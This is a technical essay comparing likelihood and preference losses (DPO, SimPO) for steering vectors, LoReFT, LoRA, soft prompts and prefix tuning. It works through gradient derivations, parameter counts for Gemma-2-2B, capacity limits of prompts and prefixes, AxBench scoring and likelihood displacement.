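# Likelihood or preference loss: how the choice plays out across LoRA, soft prompts, prefix tuning and representation fine-tuning

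## The two kinds of loss and the places where trainable parameters can sit

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Fine-tuning shifts those probabilities by training the model further on new examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of computation and memory for a model with billions of them. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning takes less because it leaves the pretrained model, called the frozen backbone, unchanged and trains only a small set of added parameters, often far less than one per cent of the original count. One backbone can serve many purposes, each with its own small file of added parameters.

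Anyone who adapts a model this way must choose where to put the added parameters and which loss to minimise in training. The parameters can alter the weights, sit in front of the input, or edit the activations passed between layers. A likelihood loss rewards the model for imitating good responses, while a preference loss rewards it for favouring one response over another. If the choices of placement and loss were independent, one could find the better loss once and use it with every placement.

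*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) aims to make a model bring a given concept into whatever it writes, using 72 pairs of responses for each concept. In one pair, the instruction asks what a fixed asset is in finance, and the concept is biochemical compounds. The first response compares a fixed asset to a protein structure and the firm's operations to a metabolism. The second is an ordinary definition that mentions depreciation and a balance sheet. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the responses with the concept, and the model to be steered wrote the ones without it. The two responses in such a pair are usually called "chosen" and "rejected", although here the chosen response is the stranger one, and the model to be steered would almost never produce it unprompted.

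Given 72 pairs and a frozen model, one could train only on the 72 chosen responses or on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Does the better choice depend on whether the trainable part is a single vector of 2,304 numbers or a million numbers spread over every attention layer?

### What each loss rewards

Write $x$ for the instruction, $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). The adapted model gives a response $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and $\theta$ stands for the added parameters alone. The likelihood loss is the negative log-probability of the chosen response:

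$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lik}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

The likelihood loss, also called supervised fine-tuning or the language-modelling loss, trains the model to raise the probability of each token in the chosen response, given the true tokens before it. It doesn't use the rejected response. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models with this loss for its steering benchmark and discarded the half of the training data that lacked the concept. A preference loss therefore has more text to learn from as well as a different goal, and comparing the two losses on the same 72 pairs doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

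The best-known preference loss is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure one first fits a reward model to human choices. One then trains the language model to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This second problem has an exact solution. The ideal model takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response's two probabilities, which is the distance its log-probability has moved from the reference model's:

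$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round, which gives the reward in terms of this change:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,[\Delta(y) + \log Z(x)]$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, and computing it is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the instruction. The standard statistical model of pairwise choice, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference of the two rewards matters, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains, for one pair, is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

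$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

DPO thus measures how much the probability of each response has changed from the reference model, and compares the change for the chosen response with the change for the rejected one.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, saw a mismatch in this. A model generates text from its own probabilities, and the reference model plays no part at that stage, so a good score on DPO's measure doesn't guarantee that the model ranks the chosen response higher. Their loss, simple preference optimisation, drops the reference and uses the average log-probability per token, with $\lvert y \rvert$ for the number of tokens:

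$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lvert y_w \rvert} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{\lvert y_l \rvert} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

SimPO averages log-probability over tokens because the total falls with every extra token. Without the average, a long chosen response would start at a disadvantage, and training would inflate the probability of long sequences to compensate. The margin $\gamma$ sets how far the chosen response's score must exceed the rejected response's. Meng and colleagues report that $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5 work well. These $\beta$ values are not comparable to those in DPO, where $\beta$ scales a total rather than an average over tokens.

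An invented example shows how the three losses differ. The chosen response has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 40. The backbone gives them total log-probabilities of −150 and −40 (natural logarithms), which is −3 per token for the unusual chosen response and −1 per token for the ordinary rejected one. Adaptation A raises the chosen response's total log-probability by 20 and leaves the rejected one's unchanged. Adaptation B lowers the rejected response's total by 20 and leaves the chosen one's unchanged. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, and $\beta = 2$ with $\gamma = 1$ for SimPO.

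| Model | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Likelihood loss per token | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | −150 | −40 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 5.01 |
| Adaptation A | −130 | −40 | 2.60 | 0.13 | 4.21 |
| Adaptation B | −150 | −60 | 3.00 | 0.13 | 4.02 |

For adaptation A, the quantity inside DPO's logistic function is 0.1 × [(−130 + 150) − (−40 + 40)] = 2, so the DPO loss is −log σ(2) = 0.13. The quantity inside SimPO's logistic function is 2 × (−2.6) − 2 × (−1.0) − 1 = −4.2, so the SimPO loss is −log σ(−4.2) = 4.21.

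The likelihood loss improves for A but not for B. This is reasonable, because B has only made one plain answer less likely, and the lost probability could have gone anywhere, including to nonsense, rather than to answers about biochemistry. The DPO loss is the same for both. The SimPO loss is slightly better for B, only because the plain answer is shorter. A change of 20 comes to 0.5 per token over its 40 tokens, but 0.4 per token in a response of 50.

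The DPO loss is also easy to reduce on this pair. It has dropped most of the way to zero, even though the ordinary answer is still $e^{90}$ times more probable than the strange one under both adaptations. The example exaggerates the effect, but it also occurs in real training. After a DPO run, Meng and colleagues found that the model gave the chosen response the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training examples. The SimPO loss is much harder to reduce here. With these settings, it falls to 0.69, where DPO started, only when the chosen response leads the rejected one by half a unit of log-probability per token, and under the backbone it starts two units per token behind.

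Nothing in SimPO's formula holds the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues still found little drift, which they credit to a small learning rate, a preference dataset that covers many domains, and the general robustness of large models. It's not clear that the first two apply to steering. Seventy-two pairs about one concept are a narrow dataset, and for the Gemma-2 models Wu and colleagues searched learning rates of 0.04 and 0.08, which are not small, though a rate for one added vector isn't directly comparable to a rate for a whole network. Among the losses built for steering, BiPO adapts DPO, and RePS takes its length normalisation from SimPO.

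### Five places for the parameters

The families differ in which part of the transformer they change. Each token enters the transformer as an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's vector, called its hidden state. In attention, each token produces a query, a key and a value. It compares its query with its own key and those of earlier tokens, then takes a weighted average of the corresponding values.

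A steering vector is the simplest addition. At one chosen layer, it shifts every hidden state $h$ by the same amount:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$$

Here $w$ is the trained vector and $\alpha$ is the steering factor, which can be adjusted after training. The shift applies to every prompt token and every generated token. Subramani, Suresh and Peters proposed such vectors in 2022 and trained them to make a target output more probable. Later researchers often skip the training and compute the vector by subtracting the average hidden state of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it. Since the vector is the same for every token, it behaves like a bias term and can be stored in the model as one if $\alpha$ is fixed.

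Low-rank representation fine-tuning, or LoReFT, also edits hidden states, but the edit depends on what is already there. In 2024 Wu, Arora and colleagues, in *ReFT*, introduced it as the strongest member of a wider family, representation fine-tuning:

$$h \leftarrow h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The $r$ rows of the matrix $R$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the space of hidden states, and $r$ is called the rank. The product $Rh$ gives the hidden state's coordinates along these $r$ directions, and $Wh + b$ gives the target coordinates. Multiplying the difference, $Wh + b - Rh$, by $R^{\top}$ gives the correction to add to $h$. The edited hidden state has coordinates $Wh + b$ along the $r$ directions and is unchanged in all directions perpendicular to them. The idea came from interpretability research, where a similar operation replaces part of one hidden state with part of another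 to test whether that part encodes a particular concept.

LoReFT edits a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt and none of the generated ones. For steering, Wu and colleagues used the first five and last five prompt tokens in *Improved Representation Steering*. The edit affects generated tokens indirectly, through their attention to those ten positions. Editing a fixed number of positions keeps the extra computation constant regardless of prompt length. The edit can't be merged into the model's weights, because a weight matrix acts on every token alike and the running hidden state has no weight matrix of its own to absorb the edit.

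Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes the weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2022). For a frozen matrix $W_M$ that turns an input $x$ of width $d$ into an output of width $e$, the adapted layer computes

$$x W_M + \alpha\, x A B^{\top}$$

where $A$ is $d \times r$ and $B$ is $e \times r$. A full update of the matrix would need $d \times e$ numbers, and this one needs $r(d + e)$. It affects every token that passes through the matrix. It also merges cleanly: one adds $\alpha A B^{\top}$ to $W_M$ once, and the model runs at its old speed. That benefit disappears when one server has to switch between many adaptations, since each would need its own merged copy of the weights.

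A soft prompt leaves the network alone and lengthens its input. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant developed the method in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). One trains $m$ vectors and places them before the embeddings of the real tokens:

$$[\,p_1, \ldots, p_m, e_1, \ldots, e_n\,]$$

The model treats the $m$ trained vectors of a soft prompt like $m$ extra words, except that they needn't match any word in the vocabulary. The embeddings of the real tokens stay the same, and the vectors influence the processing of those tokens through attention. The vectors can't be merged into the model's weights, so they occupy $m$ positions for as long as the model is in use. Wu and colleagues criticize all methods of this kind for that overhead in *ReFT*.

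Prefix tuning, from Li and Liang's *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), goes a step further in. It trains keys and values directly and puts them before the real ones in each attention layer:

$$K' = [P_K; K], \qquad V' = [P_V; V]$$

Every token in the sequence can now attend to the trained entries, which contribute to its attention output. A soft prompt also produces keys and values in each layer, but the frozen weights compute them all from the same $m$ vectors, whereas prefix tuning trains them directly in each layer. A prefix can't be merged into the weights either, but it can be stored in the cache that holds the keys and values of earlier tokens.

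### DPO's reference model comes with the backbone

Meng and colleagues list as one of DPO's drawbacks that it needs a reference model during training, which takes extra memory and computation. This is a real burden in full fine-tuning, because the weights change from the first step and a copy of the original weights must be kept. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with about 2.6 billion parameters, a second copy takes 5.2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

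A frozen backbone keeps its original weights, so one can get $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by setting the steering factor to zero, skipping the low-rank term, or leaving out the prefix. No second copy of the model is needed in memory. Each response still has to go through the model once more without the added parameters, but the reference never changes, so one can do this before training starts and store the results. For 72 pairs, that means storing 144 numbers, one per response.

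Switching off the trained parameters gives the right reference model only if the backbone is itself that reference. Rafailov and colleagues start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning and use it as the reference. An instruction-tuned backbone, such as the ones in the steering experiments, meets this condition. But if someone starts from a raw pretrained model, trains a LoRA on good responses and then continues training the same LoRA with DPO, switching it off recovers the pretrained model instead of the fine-tuned one. They need to keep a copy of the LoRA from between the two stages, which is still much smaller than a second model.

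The other problem is that the adapted model may differ from the reference before training starts. LoRA normally avoids this by starting one of its two matrices at zero, so the two models agree exactly and DPO's loss starts at 0.69. Soft prompts usually start as random vectors, and putting twenty of them in front of an instruction changes what the model does. The log-ratios are then nonzero from the start, and some of the early training presumably goes into undoing that change.

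SimPO loses most of its memory advantage over DPO for the families covered here, so the choice between them has to depend on what each one rewards.

### Place and number vary together

How many parameters are at stake depends on the model's dimensions. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Gemma 2*, gives them for the 2B version: 26 layers, hidden states of width 2,304, eight query heads, and four heads for keys and values, each of width 256. The keys for one token in one layer therefore take 4 × 256 = 1,024 numbers, and the values another 1,024. The feed-forward step has two parallel branches of width 9,216. (The report lists the width as 18,432, but its total parameter count comes out exactly right only if that figure covers both branches.)

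| Added parameters | What they edit | Where they act | Merge into weights? | Trainable parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, one layer | Hidden states | All tokens | As a bias | 2,304 | 0.00009% |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | Input | 20 extra positions | No | 46,080 | 0.0018% |
| Rank-4 LoRA, attention output only, four layers | Weights | All tokens | Yes | 69,632 | 0.0027% |
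| Rank-4 LoReFT, four layers | Hidden states | First and last five prompt tokens | No | 73,744 | 0.0028% |
| Rank-4 LoRA, all seven matrices, four layers | Weights | All tokens | Yes | 798,720 | 0.031% |
| Prefix, 20 positions, all 26 layers | Attention keys and values | 20 extra positions in every layer | No | 1,064,960 | 0.041% |

The first count is the model's width, and the second is 20 times the width. The prefix has 20 positions × 26 layers × 2,048 numbers, which together hold a key and a value. LoReFT uses two matrices of 4 × 2,304 and a bias of 4 in each layer, or 18,436 parameters. This assumes that the ten edited positions share one set of parameters, as they do in the steering experiments. Separate parameters for each position would make the total ten times larger. LoRA has two rows because its count depends heavily on which matrices it adapts. The attention output matrix maps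 vectors of width 2,048 to vectors of width 2,304, so rank 4 adds 4 × (2,048 + 2,304) = 17,408 parameters per layer. Adapting the other three attention matrices and the three feed-forward matrices as well raises that to 199,680 per layer.

The number of trainable parameters grows by a factor of 462 from the top of the table to the bottom, and almost everything else changes too. Suppose an experiment found that a preference loss is better for the steering vector and a likelihood loss is better for the prefix. This could be because preference losses work well on hidden states and badly on attention keys, or because they suit small parameter sets, wherever they sit. The difference might also come from which tokens each family touches. The result alone couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

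Choosing the configurations carefully could do much to separate the effect of where the parameters sit from the effect of how many there are. A soft prompt of 32 vectors has 73,728 parameters, only 16 fewer than the LoReFT in the table, and LoRA on the attention output is within six per cent of both. Comparing these three would be a fair test of place at roughly the same parameter count. The other two families are harder to match. A steering vector in every one of the 26 layers has only 59,904 parameters in total, and is hardly a steering vector in the usual sense. A prefix across all layers grows in steps of 53,248, so it can have either about three quarters of the target number or nearly one and a half times it.

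A family also has no typical size that one could correct for. In Wu and colleagues' *ReFT* experiments on LLaMA-7B, an older model from Meta, LoRA trains 0.826% of the model's parameter count and LoReFT 0.031%, a ratio of about 27. In the table above, however, the narrow version of LoRA is slightly smaller than LoReFT. Prefix tuning's share on LLaMA-7B is 0.039%, close to its share in the table, and it is one of the smallest methods in the *ReFT* comparison. A reader therefore can't tell from the names alone whether "LoRA against LoReFT" is a comparison at equal size or at very unequal size.

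### How AxBench scores a steered model

An experiment across families also needs one measure of success for all of them. For concept steering the usual one is the steering score from *AxBench*. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, reads each response and gives three marks of 0, 1 or 2: how well the response incorporates the concept ($c$), how well it relates to the instruction ($i$), and how fluent it is ($f$). The score is their harmonic mean:

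$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

and it is zero if any mark is zero. Full marks give 2. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and marks of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. For the fixed-asset question, a fluent essay on enzymes that never mentions finance gets nothing. A perfect textbook definition gets nothing either, because the concept is missing. The measure is strict on purpose, since it's easy to make a model mention something constantly if one doesn't mind wrecking everything else it says.

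A larger steering factor brings in more of the concept, up to a point, but damages the model's ability to follow the instruction. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues therefore sample ten instructions for each concept from AlpacaEval, a standard set of test prompts, and generate a response to each at 14 factors. They pick the best factor on five of the instructions and report the score on the other five. With 500 concepts in a test set, an average covers 2,500 judged responses, but the result for any single concept comes from five. The concepts are short machine-written labels from an interpretability project on Gemma models, and many describe particular words more than ideas.

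Prompting the model to include the concept gives scores of 0.698 and 0.731 on the two concept sets for Gemma-2-2B, and about 1.07 on both sets for the 9B model. These scores are modest, given a maximum of 2.

Researchers still use the benchmark but disagree about what it shows. Its main finding was that sparse autoencoders, which find candidate concept directions in a model without labelled data, steer far worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute this in *Steering LLMs?*, where they used a supervised procedure to select and label the directions and got sparse autoencoders close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA. Both papers use the same scoring rule, so the difference came from the effort put into one of the methods. Comparisons between losses can mislead in the same way when one loss has been tuned more carefully.

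Wu and colleagues trained with three random seeds in each of two settings, and the best scores differed by up to 0.05 between otherwise identical runs, so a gap of that size between single runs means little. They also found that training without the token that marks the end of a response led to high scores, and suspected that the judge rates longer answers more highly. Scores rose with the permitted length for nearly all the models they prompted. They kept the original limit of 128 tokens for Gemma-2 but allowed 768 for the newer Gemma-3 models, so a Gemma-3 score of 1.2 and a Gemma-2 score of 0.7 are not directly comparable.

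## What gradients and capacity arguments predict

Training changes the added parameters in small steps, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction of each step. Comparing the gradients of the likelihood and preference losses shows how each would change the same parameters. Capacity results describe which changes a prompt, a prefix or a low-rank update can make, whichever loss is used.

### One gradient minus another

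Write $g(y)$ for the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the added parameters, which is the direction that raises that probability fastest:

$$g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The likelihood loss has the gradient $-g(y_w)$, so each step moves the parameters along $g(y_w)$. For DPO, write $m = \beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]$ for the margin. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model doesn't depend on $\theta$, so its log-probabilities vanish when one differentiates, and the chain rule gives

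$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]$$

Rafailov and colleagues published this formula when they introduced DPO. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which applies DPO to models that read images, repeats the derivation and then projects the result onto a subset of the parameters. The projection doesn't change the formula's form, so it holds for every family. In each one, DPO follows the likelihood gradient of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. SimPO's gradient has the same form, with each $g$ divided by the length of its response.

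The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights each pair in the DPO gradient according to its margin $m$. It equals 0.5 when the model matches the reference and falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2. DPO therefore gives less weight to pairs whose margin is already wide, while the likelihood loss keeps raising the probability of the chosen response until every token is nearly certain.

Subtracting the rejected response's gradient from the chosen response's gradient removes whatever the two have in common. If both responses open with the same five words, the contributions of those words cancel exactly. A shared topic or tone cancels only roughly, because the words and their contexts differ. This suggests an argument for using preference losses with small parametrisations. A single vector can't learn everything about the chosen responses, so removing the parts that don't distinguish them from the rejected ones should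 help.

### The argument applied to a single vector

The derivation in this subsection is elementary and doesn't come from a published paper, except where a source is named. A steering vector $w$ shifts the hidden state $h_t$ of every token by $\alpha w$, so its gradient adds up the effects at all tokens:

$$g(y) = \alpha \sum_t \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial h_t}$$

The sum is a single vector, and it can be long only if many tokens across many pairs require a similar shift. *MetaSteer* (2026) works out the simplest case, a choice between two next tokens with the shift at the final hidden state. The gap between their log-probabilities is then linear in the hidden state, and its gradient is a fixed vector for that pair of tokens. But the vector depends on the tokens, and the algebra does not guarantee a direction common to all 72 pairs. If the differences point in many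 unrelated directions, their average is short, and a single vector will do badly under either loss.

Ordinary preference training provides a little evidence on this. *GAW-PO* (2026) compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradients of chosen responses, and spares the token if they align. Replacing the single average chosen gradient with four cluster centres raised the overall score from 47.82 to 47.94, while using two clusters lowered it. These differences are too small to show that one average direction is inadequate, but this result from a general preference dataset may not apply to concept steering.

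The cancellation argument has a further difficulty in the steering data of Wu and colleagues, where the model to be steered wrote the rejected responses. For text that a model samples from its own probabilities, the average of $g(y)$ is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, g(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If the added parameters start out with no effect, the rejected responses contribute only sampling noise to the first step, so DPO and the likelihood loss begin in nearly the same direction. The identity behind this assumes ordinary sampling and fails if the model always picked its most probable token. It also stops holding once training has moved the model. From then on, the rejected term pushes the model further away from its original answers, which makes the two losses differ, but not by cancelling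 shared content.

Subtraction also doesn't isolate the concept. Two different models wrote the chosen and rejected responses, so the difference between their styles remains along with the biochemistry. The responses mostly share what Gemma already predicts well, which contributes little to the likelihood gradient anyway. The argument for pairing a small parametrisation with a preference loss is stronger when a third model wrote both responses in the same style. It's weak for the existing steering data, where any advantage for the preference loss probably comes from later in training.

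### Which families start at the reference

DPO's first steps depend on whether the added parameters change the model's output before training. A steering vector that starts at zero doesn't change it, and neither does a LoRA with one matrix, usually $B$, at zero. When $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is also zero because it contains a factor of $B$, so the first step changes only $B$. Under both losses, that step can use only the $r$ input directions set by $A$'s random initialization.

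LoReFT's starting point depends on the implementation. If $W$ starts as a copy of $R$ and $b$ starts at zero, the edit $R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$ is zero for every hidden state. If $W$ starts as an unrelated random matrix, the edit overwrites $r$ coordinates of each edited token's hidden state with arbitrary values.

Soft prompts and prefixes have no such neutral setting, because attention weights are always positive. If all positions received equal attention, 20 trained positions in front of a 30-token instruction would receive 40 per cent of the attention from the instruction's last token. One could set the trained keys so that they receive almost no attention, but then their gradients would almost vanish too.

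Suppose a random prompt damages the model, so that the chosen response loses 10 units of log-probability and the ordinary rejected response loses 30, because the model had been confident about it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 2 and the DPO loss is 0.13, as if the model had learned the pair, so the gradient weight drops to 0.12 before training begins. If both responses lose 30, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69, the same as for an undamaged model. The DPO loss then does not directly reward repairing the damage, whereas the likelihood loss falls as soon as the chosen response regains probability.

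Storing the initial prompt and using the model with that prompt as the reference restores a zero margin, but DPO then measures change from a damaged model. It seems better to start from the embeddings of a sensible written instruction, or to train the prompt briefly with the likelihood loss and keep that version as the reference. Both fixes are inferred from the formula and untested.

### What a prefix can change

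Even a well-initialised prefix has a restricted effect. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, showed that prefix tuning is strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, even with the same number of trainable parameters. Take a single trained entry with value $v_P$. If token $i$ gives it a share $a_i$ of its attention, the output of that attention head changes from $o_i$ to

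$$o_i' = (1 - a_i)\,o_i + a_i v_P$$

The prefix reduces the token's attention to every part of the real text by the same factor, so a token that attended three times as much to "asset" as to "finance" still does. The prefix also adds a vector in a fixed direction, and the text affects only the vector's size. With more trained entries, the added vector could vary within a larger space, but Petrov and colleagues found that attention within the prefix hardly varied across inputs. Within one layer, a prefix therefore behaves much like a steering vector whose scaling factor differs from token to token.

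They tested the consequences on small transformers. A model trained to sort digits in ascending order reached 85 per cent accuracy at sorting them in descending order after full fine-tuning, and 0 per cent after prefix tuning. When a model had already learned four tasks, a prefix could select any one of them with at least 90 per cent accuracy. In a 40-layer model, a prefix also combined two known skills, sorting and then adding one to each digit, with 93 per cent accuracy, but reached only 1 per cent on an unfamiliar counting task. On this account, a prefix can bring out skills the model learned in pretraining but can't teach it a task that needs a new pattern of attention.

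A soft prompt is more restricted still, since the frozen weights compute its keys and values in the deeper layers. But it can produce more distinct outputs than a real token can. Prompting LLaMA-7B with different single tokens gives 24,426 different completions. Petrov and colleagues varied one trained vector instead and found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute this explanation. They report that prefixes in deep language models change attention patterns considerably but still perform badly. With one training example per class, prefix tuning on LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 21.3 per cent on the BigBench tasks, against 67.4 for LoRA. They attribute the poor performance to the share $a_i$, because a prefix that is long relative to the input outweighs the input, and a short one has little effect. The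 two accounts differ less than they seem to. Petrov and colleagues had already shown that a prefix in one layer can alter attention in the next, though only in a limited way, so large changes in attention don't prove that a prefix can produce the changes a task needs. The trade-off that Wang and colleagues describe also follows from the same equation. If every token received equal attention, the 40 per cent share in the example above would fall to 13 per cent after 100 tokens of response.

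Written prompts have a similar problem with length. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that prompts much shorter than the task add little, while much longer ones tend to produce the same answer to every query of a given length.

A different account comes from meta-learning, the study of models that learn how to adapt. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor and a prompt as evidence about which task it faces. The researchers pretrained small models on sequences of coin flips, with each coin's bias drawn uniformly at random. A soft prompt of six vectors adapted the model perfectly to a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. But soft prompts failed, even with 25 vectors, when half the sequences came from that coin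 and half from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Evidence about a single coin narrows the plausible biases around one value, so no run of flips can favour 0.2 and 0.8 equally while ruling out 0.5. Rank-4 LoRA, which changes how the model processes evidence, reached the best possible prediction on the same mixture.

The Bayesian theory doesn't strictly cover soft prompts, because they aren't real evidence. In the same experiments, a soft prompt also got surprisingly good predictions out of an untrained transformer. Still, the theory correctly predicted where soft prompts would fail in the pretrained transformer.

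Some theorems show that prompts can approximate almost any function, but they rely on transformers with specially constructed weights. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, calculate that one such construction would need a prompt longer than $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorise two pairs of inputs and outputs. They also prove that, for any given transformer, the number of pairs a prompt can reliably store grows at most in proportion to its length and can't exceed a fixed limit, however long the prompt. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) had already constructed a dataset of two examples with a token in common that a single-layer transformer can't memorise with a prompt of any length.

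### What the limits mean for each loss

If no setting of the parameters produces a behaviour, changing the loss won't help. But the likelihood loss requires more of the model than DPO does. It reaches its minimum only when the model reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses token by token. The DPO loss can fall close to zero if the chosen responses only become more likely relative to the rejected ones, and a comparison carries at most one bit, whereas a full response carries many. Memory limits should therefore affect likelihood training first, although a prompt that can't memorise 72 responses may generalise better as a result.

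The two-coin problem also arises with a preference loss. Suppose the chosen sequences come equally from the 20 per cent coin and the 80 per cent coin, and the rejected ones from a fair coin. If a prompt makes the model predict the 20 per cent coin, typical sequences from the 80 per cent coin lose more probability than those from the fair coin, so the preference is reversed in about half the pairs. This is a thought experiment, since Genewein and colleagues trained everything with the likelihood loss.

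These limits may hardly matter for concept steering. Gemma can already write about biochemistry, so steering is closer to bringing out a skill than to teaching one. The limits should matter more for tasks that require new procedures, where the placement of the adapter also matters within a family of methods. For example, LoRA on the query and key matrices can change a layer's attention pattern directly, which LoRA on that layer's attention output alone can't do.

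### When the chosen response loses probability

DPO rewards a wider gap between the changes in the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, and that gap can widen while both responses become less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training even as the loss falls. The lost probability moves to other responses, which may be harmless paraphrases or worse responses.

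Preference training can backfire even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. In another experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on pairs of its own answers to refuse more unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. In over 70 per cent of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one.

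The gradient formula shows how this can happen. Take one small step on one pair, and let $\eta$ stand for the step size times the DPO weight. To first order, the chosen log-probability changes by

$$\eta\,\big[\lVert g(y_w)\rVert^2 - \langle g(y_w), g(y_l)\rangle\big]$$

and the gap between the two log-probabilities changes by $\eta\,\lVert g(y_w) - g(y_l)\rVert^2$, which is never negative. The chosen response loses probability whenever the rejected gradient points in a similar direction and is long enough. A likelihood step has no second term, so on a single pair a small enough one can't lower the chosen response.

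An invented example shows what happens when a family can use only some directions. Suppose the full model has two trainable directions, with chosen gradient (1, 1) and rejected gradient (3, 0). Changes are in units of $\eta$.

| Directions the family can use | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| First only | −2 | −6 | +4 |
| Second only | +1 | 0 | +1 |

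Restricting the parameters can make displacement worse or remove it, depending on whether the restricted family keeps the directions that the two responses share or those that separate them. The number of parameters alone is therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

Razin and colleagues' theory treats the hidden states and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into token scores, as freely trainable. It yields the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which has the same form as the condition above. The score is the inner product of the summed final hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, minus the squared norm of the chosen sum. It correctly ranked subsets of 512 training pairs by how far the probability of the chosen responses fell, while edit distance did not. Among the pairs with the lowest scores, the chosen responses gained probability.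 *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute displacement to similar responses but measure similarity in different ways.

None of these methods trains the unembedding matrix, so the theory doesn't apply directly. A weight matrix's gradient combines the activations entering the matrix with the backpropagated error signal. Two responses with similar activations therefore tend to have overlapping gradients, in LoRA as in full fine-tuning. A steering vector's gradient contains only the error signals. By this reasoning, which Razin and colleagues don't test, the CHES score should predict displacement better for LoRA than for a single vector.

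Steering pairs also look safer than refusal pairs. The chosen response is improbable at first, so its gradient is large, while the gradients of the model's own rejected responses average out to about zero. The chosen response should therefore gain probability early in training. The risk that it loses probability grows later, when the rejected response has become the improbable one and has the larger gradient.

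Earlier work had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, which would make small parametrisations more vulnerable. Razin and colleagues' one-prompt experiments show that displacement can occur without a shortage of capacity, but they don't rule out that capacity matters. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell on test data after DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) found falling chosen probabilities in Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with LoRA, so a low-rank update doesn't prevent displacement. A modified loss reduced the fall without stopping it. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing LoRA at several ranks, a soft prompt and the full model, all trained on the same pairs.

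### Predictions that experiments can check

- On steering pairs with model-written rejected responses, the likelihood loss and DPO should push a zero-initialised vector in nearly the same direction at the first step and diverge later.
- The advantage of a preference loss for small parametrisations should grow if one other model writes both responses, because more of the irrelevant style then cancels.
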